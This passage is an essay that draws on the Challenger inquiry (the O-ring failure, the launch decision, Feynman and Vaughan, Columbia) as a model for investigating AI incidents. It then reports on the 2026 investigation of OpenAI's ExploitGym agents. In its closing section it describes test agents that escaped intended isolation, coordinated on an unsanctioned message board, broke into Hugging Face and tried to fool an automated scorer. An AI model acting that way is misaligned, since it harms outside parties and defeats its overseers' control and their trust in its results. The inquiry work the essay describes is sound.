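# The Rogers Commission on Challenger as a model for AI incident inquiries

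## What the Rogers Commission did and what it found

From February to June 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, investigated the loss of the shuttle. It was an ad hoc commission, which a government sets up to investigate one event and dissolves once it has reported. In 2026 researchers and lawmakers proposed independent bodies to investigate serious AI incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or acts seriously outside what its developers or users intended. The Challenger inquiry is one of the best-documented precedents for such bodies.

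Challenger lifted off from Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 11:38 a.m. on January 28, 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The air temperature was 36°F. The shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and two solid rocket boosters attached to the tank's sides. Less than a second after ignition, smoke puffed from a joint near the bottom of the right booster. At about 58 seconds, a flame appeared in the same place and reached the external tank. The tank failed, and at about 73 seconds the vehicle broke apart. All seven people aboard died: Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Judith Resnik, Ellison Onizuka, Ronald McNair, Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes this sequence, which investigators pieced together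 from launch film, telemetry and wreckage.

### How the inquiry worked

President Ronald Reagan created the commission on February 3, six days after the accident. Executive Order 12546 directed it to establish the probable cause or causes and recommend corrective action (Reagan Library, 1986). The commission had 120 days to report and was to dissolve 60 days after that. Reagan also told the head of NASA to supply whatever money, facilities and staff the commission needed, so the agency under investigation was supporting its investigators. The commission had no subpoena power, although the White House said Reagan would grant it if necessary (Los Angeles Times, *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*). Rogers told reporters at the outset that the inquiry was "not adversarial as far as NASA is concerned."

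Rogers was a lawyer who had served as attorney general and secretary of state. The preface to the Rogers Commission's report described the members as people "not connected with the mission," but some had ties to NASA. The report listed the careers of 13 members. The vice chairman, Neil Armstrong, had commanded the first Moon landing, Sally Ride was still an active astronaut, and the engineers Eugene Covert and Robert Rummel held NASA public service awards. The physicist Richard Feynman, the Air Force general Donald Kutyna and the Boeing executive Joseph Sutter also served. The investigative staff included four FBI agents, a serving NASA astronaut and a metallurgist from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

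At first the commissioners expected to supervise NASA's own investigation. According to a slide in the commission's hearing record, NASA had set up a task force on February 5 under Jesse Moore, its associate administrator for space flight. Moore was the most senior official in the chain that had approved the launch.

That arrangement lasted about ten days. In a closed session on February 10, the Rogers Commission learned that the booster joint had a history of problems and that the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had at first advised against launching. It questioned the people involved at Kennedy on February 14. The next day Rogers announced that the decision process "may have been flawed" and that NASA's acting administrator had been asked to keep anyone involved in it off the agency's investigating teams. From then on the commissioners investigated for themselves. They split into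 four panels, on accident analysis, development and production, pre-launch activities, and mission planning, and NASA rearranged its own teams to match. The commission held public hearings on the launch decision from February 25 to 27.

The commission and its staff interviewed more than 160 people and collected some 6,300 documents. NASA's effort was far larger, with more than 1,300 of its own employees, 1,600 people from other agencies and 3,100 from its contractors. The February 15 request had removed individuals with something to defend, but NASA and Thiokol also had something to defend, and their engineers still ran the tests on the suspect joint. In early March Rogers had a small team of outside rocket specialists assembled to validate those tests. The commission's independence on technical questions therefore depended on how well a few people could check the work of thousands.

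### Why the joint leaked

Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each booster's motor reached Florida as four steel segments packed with solid fuel, which crews at Kennedy stacked. At each joint they made, called a field joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped slot in the top of the lower segment (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. The primary O-ring was supposed to stop the hot gas, and the secondary sat behind it as a backup. Putty on the inner side kept the flame away from the rubber.

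The Rogers Commission explained that the seal depended on gas pressure from the rocket. At ignition, the pressure was meant to push the putty outward like a piston. The air trapped ahead of the putty would then drive the primary O-ring across its groove and wedge it into the gap between tang and clevis. Ideally this happened within 100 to 200 milliseconds, because the same pressure was also opening the gap. It bent the tang and the inner leg of the clevis away from each other, an effect engineers called joint rotation. The gap could widen by 0.029 inches at the primary O-ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary, and it finished opening at about 600 milliseconds.

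Cold made the O-ring less able to seal the joint. A squeezed O-ring has to spring back toward its round shape to follow the opening gap, and in tests an O-ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F. The joint that failed was also tight, with an average gap before ignition of probably 0.004 inches. This squashed the ring against all three walls of its groove and left no space for gas to get behind it and push it into the gap. A warm ring would have pulled free of the walls as the gap opened, but the cold ring stayed flat and gas blew past it.

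The commission had laboratory rigs built to test this. With a starting gap of 0.004 inches, the O-rings failed to seal at 25°F, were unreliable at 40 and 50°F, and consistently kept gas from getting past only at 55°F. With a looser gap of 0.020 inches, most of them sealed even at 25°F. The estimated temperature at the point of failure on Challenger was 28°F, give or take five degrees. The commission acknowledged that the rigs were much smaller than a booster and did not reproduce everything a real joint goes through. Other joints on Challenger had similar gaps and were similarly cold, and nobody knows whether they were damaged too. This is presumably why the commission attributed the seal's failure to a faulty design rather than to the cold alone. It found the design "unacceptably sensitive" to temperature, dimensions, materials, reuse, processing and the motion of the joint under load.

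### The teleconference of January 27

NASA prepared each launch through a series of reviews. Contractors certified their hardware to project managers at the NASA centers (Level III), who answered to the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich (Level II), who answered to Moore at headquarters (Level I). An issue that Level III regarded as settled might not reach Level II or Level I.

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the pad would fall to the low twenties overnight. A first call with Marshall began at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be advising a delay, and he suggested to his superior, Stanley Reinartz, that Aldrich should know. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that the decision not to take the matter higher was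 his.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold would slow the primary O-ring until the secondary might no longer be able to take over. He told the commission that sealing with cold rubber was like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence was flight 51-C in January 1985, whose O-rings had been at 53°F, the lowest temperature to date. After that flight he had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had got past the primary. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

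The NASA managers objected on several grounds, some of them reasonable. Soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not obviously separate good flights from bad. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that under such a rule NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, said he could not recommend launching, then asked for five minutes off the line.

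Thiokol's private caucus lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again, with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) then made the decision without the engineers. They reasoned that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary failed. Mason and Lund remembered the discussion as calm and factual.

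Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its motor was ready to fly. That night, he said, the company instead tried to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. He said he did not notice the change until days later.

Whether NASA ordered Thiokol to reconsider remains in dispute, though the testimony is better evidence of pressure than of an order. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, testified to the Rogers Commission that the company "was directed to reassess all the data." Mulloy denied this and pointed out that Thiokol had asked for the caucus. The commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall" and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

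At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a rationale for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald went on arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in person at Kennedy, and told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Around 11:30 the two managers telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ships that would recover the spent boosters, which were struggling in high seas, and touched on ice at the pad, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy defended the omission on the grounds that no launch rule had been broken and that Level III had resolved what was a Level III issue. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it was settled. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain and did not pass the information on.

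At a hearing a month later, Rogers asked Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of Kennedy Space Center whether they had known of Thiokol's objections before the launch, and all four said no.

### What the temperature data showed

Boisjoly was right about the cold, and the flight records already contained the evidence. On the night of January 27, the managers looked only at flights that had come back with damaged O-rings. Seven of these had damage in a field joint, and the table published by the Rogers Commission lists their joint temperatures as 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. There is no clear trend among those seven flights, and the coldest and warmest each had two damaged field joints.

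Leaving out the flights with no damage was a mistake, because they show how often a launch at a given temperature went well. When the commission added them back, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300.

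The commission's flight-by-flight table makes it possible to check this count and to vary it:

| Flights with O-ring damage | 63°F or below | 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all 24 flights (the commission's count) | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| Field joints, without the flight whose boosters sank | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Field joints, only flights with a 200 psi leak check | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
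| Field and nozzle joints, without the flight whose boosters sank | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 |

The commission's figure of 20 includes STS-4, the fourth shuttle flight, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, but excluding it changes little. A change in the leak check matters more. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the two O-rings, and in early 1984 they raised the pressure in the field joints from 50 or 100 pounds per square inch to 200. The higher pressure tended to blow holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the O-rings. All four cold flights came after this change, so a skeptic could have blamed the pressure instead of the cold. Comparing only flights tested at the higher pressure answers that objection fairly well.

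Including the joints where the exhaust nozzle met the booster makes the contrast between cold and warm launches much weaker, because nozzle O-rings suffered damage in all weather. But Challenger's leak was in a field joint, so the field-joint count is the relevant one. Elsewhere, the Rogers Commission reported that four of 21 launches at 61°F or above showed damage, as did every launch below 61°F. The two counts agree if the 63°F flight is counted as warm.

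Even the complete data included nothing below 53°F, and Challenger's joint was about 25 degrees colder than that. A plot of the data could have shown that the risk rose as the temperature fell, though not exactly what would happen at Challenger's temperature. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made such a plot.

### Findings and recommendations

The Rogers Commission named the decision to launch as a contributing cause, in addition to the physical cause. It found that the officials who made the decision did not know about the O-rings' recent history, Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition, and that they would very probably have waited if they had. It faulted Marshall for a tendency to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. It also found the reversal of the burden of proof that Lund had described in NASA's response to ice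 on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight, but NASA seemed to want proof that the flight was unsafe. The commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous and ruled out the ice as a cause.

The commission devoted a separate chapter to the history of the joint. Thiokol's designers had expected the joint to close under pressure, but a 1977 test showed that it opened. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. The commission traced the next nine years through memos and reviews. O-ring erosion appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In December 1982 Marshall formally stopped counting the secondary O-ring as a dependable backup, but managers at Marshall and Thiokol continued to rely on it. By 1984 the case for flying was that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and that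 an O-ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing. In April 1985 a nozzle O-ring lost 0.171 inches. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem, and Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights without Aldrich or Moore knowing.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the repair was far from finished. Rogers asked the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request why he had done so, and the engineer answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch, an entry Mulloy called an error. The commission judged that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a rising risk because they had got away with it the last time.

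The Rogers Commission reported that it had heard many hours of testimony before realizing that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and there was none on the team that managed the countdown.

Reagan received the 256-page report on June 9, 126 days after he had signed the order. The Rogers Commission adopted its nine recommendations unanimously:

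1. Redesign the booster joint, with a committee from the National Research Council, a body outside NASA, overseeing the work.
2. Give the shuttle program manager real authority over the centers, bring astronauts into management and create a shuttle safety panel.
3. Review every part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, with an outside audit.
4. Set up a safety office, independent of the programs, that reports directly to the head of NASA.
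5. Improve communication, above all from Marshall.
6. Make landings safer.
7. Work on launch aborts and crew escape.
8. Set a flight rate that NASA's resources can support, and stop relying on the shuttle as the main way to reach space.
9. Tighten maintenance of the most critical parts.

Some of this work had begun before the report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blames Shuttle Disaster on Poor Design, Management*. In a letter of June 13, reprinted by the National Academies Press, Reagan gave NASA 30 days to explain how and when it would carry out the recommendations. The commission had asked for a progress report after a year, and in *Implementation of the Recommendations* NASA promised one for June 1987, by which time the commission would no longer exist. The National Research Council could monitor the redesign and the audit of critical parts, but NASA would report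 on its own progress on much of the rest.

The science committee of the House of Representatives reviewed the commission's five volumes, searched its document database and held its own hearings. In its report, later in 1986, the committee disagreed with the commission that poor communication was the fundamental problem. It blamed years of poor technical judgment by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, who had plenty of information about the joint and failed to act on it.

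The commission's own evidence gives the committee considerable support. Level I, Moore's level of management, received a briefing on the history of O-ring erosion in August 1985. The Rogers Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but the shuttle kept flying. Better reporting lines might have carried Boisjoly's warning to Moore on January 27, and Lucas and the launch director both testified that they would have objected to the launch had they known what the engineers thought. But they testified in public after seven people had died, so their statements may not show what they would have done before the launch.

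## What Feynman and Vaughan added to the official account

Two later accounts go further than the Rogers Commission in explaining why NASA kept flying with a joint it knew was faulty. Richard Feynman, one of the commissioners, wrote a separate analysis of how NASA judged risk, published as Appendix F in the second volume of the commission's report. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the commission's own evidence to dispute its portrayal of the managers.

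### How Appendix F came to be printed

Most people know Feynman for an experiment at a public hearing in February 1986. He squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, put it in ice water and showed that it did not spring back when he released it. In a lecture published in Caltech's magazine, Feynman (1987) credited the idea to Donald Kutyna, who had telephoned to ask him what cold does to rubber. He also admitted that he had tried the experiment beforehand.

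For what became Appendix F, Feynman examined the shuttle's main engines and computers to find out whether the boosters were a special case. He sent his findings to Alton Keel, the commission's executive officer, who said he would show them to everyone. Feynman later found that neither the other commissioners nor the staff had seen them. When the commissioners did read the paper, they liked it, but by then they were spending their meetings on the report's wording and the color of its cover. Feynman settled for publishing it as an appendix, and Keel then crossed out whole sections he considered repetitive.

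Feynman's quarrel with Rogers was sharpest over a tenth recommendation, which Rogers proposed after the commission had agreed on nine. It strongly recommended that the administration and the nation continue to support NASA. Feynman objected that the commission had never discussed this and that Reagan had not asked for it. The recommendation reminded him of a briefing in which NASA had called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" and then declared the shuttle safe to fly. Rogers told him that the other members had outvoted him by telephone. Feynman called three of them, and two seemed never to have heard of it.

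Feynman then sent Rogers a telegram asking him to remove Feynman's signature from the report unless the commission dropped the tenth recommendation and printed the appendix as its editor had left it. Kutyna mediated. The commission turned the recommendation into a closing thought that only "urges" support for NASA and included the appendix, and Feynman signed. This account is Feynman's, though he also said that Rogers had run the commission well.

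Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* describes Feynman as threatening to resign, but he said he had threatened only to withhold his signature. Appendix F was a limited dissent. Feynman did not dispute the commission's account of the cause, and he joined in its nine recommendations. He objected to the reassurance at the end of the commission's report, and he argued that NASA's standards had slipped in areas well beyond the boosters.

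### Feynman's argument about risk

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* begins with a disagreement inside NASA over the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 flights, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The best evidence of the risk was the record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. With special care, the failure rate might fall below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk per flight.

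NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also argued that the high success rate of crewed flights had led those programs to rely on engineering judgment instead of numerical probability. He pointed out that they were relying on the record of past flights while refusing to calculate a probability from it. He also asked why, if engineering judgment was the standard, the engineers' judgment differed so much from the managers'.

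At Marshall, Feynman asked three engineers and Judson Lovingood, a manager, to write down the chance that an engine failure would cause the loss of a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it and then, when Feynman pressed him, said 1 in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The estimates may have depended on a person's employer as well as on whether they were an engineer or a manager.

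The two figures can now be tested against the shuttle's complete record of 135 missions and two losses, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If every flight carries the same independent risk p of loss, the chance of two or more losses is 1 − (1 − p)^135 − 135p(1 − p)^134.

| | Managers' figure (1 in 100,000) | Engineers' figure (1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in 135 flights | 0.00135 | 1.35 |
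| Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights | about 1 in a million | 39% |
| Chance of at least one loss in the 110 flights after Challenger | about 1 in 900 | 67% |

The last row is the fairer test of Feynman's argument, because he wrote after Challenger and already knew about one of the losses. The managers' figure fits poorly on either test. But two losses are too few to show that the engineers' figure was exactly right. They are compatible with any constant risk from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 550, and the risk was probably not constant, since NASA redesigned the booster joint after 1986.

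Feynman also attacked the reasoning that had made the O-rings look safe. On flight 51-C, in January 1985, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, an O-ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the O-rings to a bridge designed to stand three times its expected load, with the margin covering unknown loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for any cracks. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next one.

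NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it relied on a curve fitted to data from a similar material. The data points ranged from half to double the curve's values. Feynman wrote that for this reason alone, real erosion could easily be double the prediction.

Feynman found that standards had slipped in the same way for the main engines. NASA originally let a part fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at exactly that time. Defenders of the limit also said that a crack was only a maintenance problem and that a blade had not failed until it broke.

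The flight software was the exception, and Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards there. Programmers checked each new line of code, then larger and larger sections. A separate group then tested the finished product as a suspicious customer would. An error found at that stage counted as very serious, and there had been only about six. Feynman warned against managers' suggestions that NASA cut back the tests. He did not praise all of the electronics, since some temperature sensors were still in use 18 months after they had begun to fail.

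Feynman left open why managers gave such a low figure for the risk. He wrote that they might have wanted to reassure the people who paid for the shuttle, or they might sincerely have believed the figure. Vaughan's research supports the second explanation.

### What Vaughan found in the archives

Vaughan was already comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and she expected Challenger to be a case of misconduct in which a government agency broke its own rules under pressure. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how this hypothesis proved wrong in the 13th month of her research, after she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's written procedures. In each case the managers had done what the rules required.

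Lawrence Mulloy repeatedly waived a 1985 launch constraint, and commissioners at the hearings took "waive" to mean "ignore." Vaughan found that the constraint required an extra review before each launch, and that a waiver was a signed document recording the review and granting an exception. This clears Mulloy of breaking the rule, but it does not show that the reviews were good. Vaughan thought they were not, and called the whole history "an incremental descent into poor judgment."

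Vaughan called the gradual process by which a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning sign the "normalization of deviance." She repeatedly found the same five steps in the booster records: a sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return then became a reason to accept the next instance of damage.

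The sequence began in 1981, when engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate its first case of O-ring erosion. That decision gave later reviews a standard for judging new damage.

Flight 51-C should have been harder to accept. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of record cold, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) judged that the joint had nearly failed. Engineers realized they needed data on cold and erosion. But the erosion of the primary O-ring was within past experience, the secondary was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so getting the data did not become a priority.

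Three months later a nozzle O-ring eroded well beyond the supposed maximum. NASA acknowledged the danger by imposing the launch constraint, but after a review it waived the constraint and kept flying. The Columbia board compared the range of damage that NASA considered familiar to "an elastic waistband" because it expanded to include worse damage.

Engineers took part in these decisions willingly. According to Vaughan, the engineers who opposed the launch on January 27 had prepared the analyses that justified earlier flights. Leon Ray, the Marshall engineer whose 1977 memo the commission presented as an early warning, later joined a team that carried out the fixes he had proposed. Vaughan found that before the teleconference, Ray and Roger Boisjoly had both considered the boosters an acceptable risk.

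Vaughan and the Columbia board both rejected Feynman's comparison of the O-ring decisions to Russian roulette, arguing that someone playing roulette knows the danger. But Feynman was criticizing the inference from one safe flight to the next, and that criticism holds whether or not the managers knew they were gambling. He also wrote that officials had "fooled themselves" with apparently logical arguments, which is close to Vaughan's view.

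Vaughan gave two reasons why the process lasted so long. One was pressure to produce, which she called the culture of production. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program, and NASA's leaders responded by watching costs and speeding up the launch schedule. Engineers and managers came to see trade-offs between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of their work. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings."

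Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labor and reporting lines keep people from seeing what others know, without anyone hiding it. At the lowest level of NASA's launch reviews, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the same material took up two pages and ten minutes, and the engineers' doubts were no longer included. Outside safety bodies visited rarely and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. The O-ring damage was also hard to interpret, since several flights without damage might follow one with it.

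Vaughan's evidence came largely from the Rogers Commission, which had collected every document it could about the boosters and deposited its files in the National Archives. She used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts. Nearly 60% of the people interviewed had never testified in public. She also conducted her own interviews and obtained risk assessments under the Freedom of Information Act, but acknowledged that she could never have gathered so much evidence alone.

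Vaughan had more time than the commission. The commissioners depended on briefings from their investigators and searched the document database by keyword, so they saw memos without the history behind them. They also knew the launch had ended in disaster, and this affected their choice of witnesses. Vaughan reported that, of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favored it. Nobody brought all the participants together afterward to compare what they knew. Some first learned what had happened at the other sites from the draft of her book.

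### Objections to Vaughan

Vaughan sent that draft to the people she had interviewed, and by her account only Boisjoly, who had spent years helping her understand the joint, objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He and Allan McDonald had both testified that NASA pressured Thiokol. Feynman recalled that McDonald had come to a closed commission meeting on his own initiative to report that the engineers had opposed the launch.

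Vaughan argued that everyone on the call, including the objectors, acted as NASA's culture had taught them to. They expected numbers, respected rank and left the final decision to managers. That describes the meeting well, but the pressure was still real. In one interview she quoted as evidence of culture, an engineer who regretted not doing everything he could to stop the launch gave his rank as the reason, saying, "I'm not of that grade structure."

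The sociologist Charles Perrow made this objection in general terms, charging that Vaughan attributed to culture what was the effect of power. Her account does include power, but mostly in the distant budget decisions that shaped what people at NASA took for granted. Perrow's point applies better to the half hour in which four Thiokol managers, facing an unhappy customer, overruled their engineers.

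In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) objected on moral grounds to Vaughan's claim that the launch decision was unlikely to have come out differently, given the participants' cultures. He argued that this relieved everyone of responsibility, and that "mistake" was the wrong word for a choice to risk seven lives. In his view, managers should have told their superiors about the engineers' objections even if the rules did not require it. He also challenged Vaughan with her own finding that top NASA officials had "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system.

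Vaughan and Allinson also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. Vaughan held that it had shifted to the engineers because Thiokol was departing from its own earlier position. Allinson answered that it always lies with those who want to launch, since nobody can prove that a flight is certain to fail. Allinson's argument is stronger, although he weakened it by claiming that the engineers had voted unanimously against launching, which conflicts with Vaughan's count.

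Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the accident better than the night before the launch, and even for 1985 she may have made the warnings sound too routine. Boisjoly wrote that year that a joint failure could be a catastrophe. Vaughan pointed out that "catastrophe" was a standard category at NASA, which applied it to more than 700 shuttle parts. But Feynman described letters from other engineers that contained phrases such as "HELP!" and "RED ALERT," which were not standard categories. The Columbia board adopted much of Vaughan's analysis but also recognized that the booster engineers had left a record of growing concern.

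### The Columbia investigation

Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank and broken the heat shield on the left wing.

NASA set up the Columbia investigation under a plan it had written after Challenger. The plan named the holders of certain government posts as board members in advance. The press complained that everyone on the board had ties to the government, and within about a month the board had gained five more members. One of them was Sally Ride, who had served on the Rogers Commission and said she heard "echoes" of Challenger.

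The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, just as it had not allowed for O-ring erosion, but foam may have come off on every flight. NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than earlier strikes and kept flying. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the strike was dangerous without the images that could have shown it. They instead used a computer model 400 times outside the limits of its testing.

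The board's report used Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, for both accidents, but this does not independently confirm her theory. Vaughan (2006) recounted in *NASA Revisited* that the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, read her book two weeks after the accident and championed its ideas, and that she later joined the staff and wrote a chapter of the report. However, the board's investigators also gathered their own evidence, finding that NASA had stopped launches to fix other faults from the same period, including damaged wiring. NASA's caution about those faults supports the idea that it had grown used to this one. The board also stated that explaining a decision by its context does not excuse the people who made it. Allinson had criticized Vaughan's book on this point.

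NASA had made many of the changes that the Rogers Commission recommended, but the Columbia board found that managers had undone them over time. Under pressure to save money, NASA had moved more work to contractors and cut its safety staff, so fewer people were left to check the contractors' judgment. After Challenger, NASA also began labeling familiar problems "in-family" so that new ones would get more attention, but this reform backfired when the foam strikes came to count as familiar. Safety representatives had been absent from the 1986 teleconference. They attended the 2003 meetings about the foam, but the board found that they "simply listened and concurred."

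## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The test, called ExploitGym, measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

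On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports the findings of three outsiders to whom OpenAI had given access while its investigation was still under way.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days on its premises. After they raised questions about gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

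OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the records the team saw dated from July 7 or later. The team could address seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

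The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and remedies. It also excluded how training had produced the behavior. In 1986 Reagan, not NASA, wrote the Rogers Commission's instructions, and the first was to establish the cause of the accident.

OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from the report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. It limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

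Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions, praised OpenAI's openness and said the exercise set "an excellent precedent."

Critics answered that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, supplied the records and held a veto over parts of the text, and it could decline to invite the same people back. It could also take public credit for submitting to outside scrutiny. Some critics thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the period the investigators could examine in detail. The only transcript they saw from before July 6 showed agents using a message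 board on June 26.

The critics were right about the terms, but a withdrawal would have left OpenAI's report as the main account of the agents' behavior. The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate. The agents believed, wrongly, that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by an unintended route, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company that accepted only OpenAI's explanation might hide its answers better but do nothing about agents trying to fool the scorer.

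### Problems with the evidence

The investigators worked mainly from the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records what an agent wrote, reasoned and did during one run. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied a broader set, covering agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

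To test how complete this set was, the team drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13. The test let the team check what OpenAI had given them, but only for those dates.

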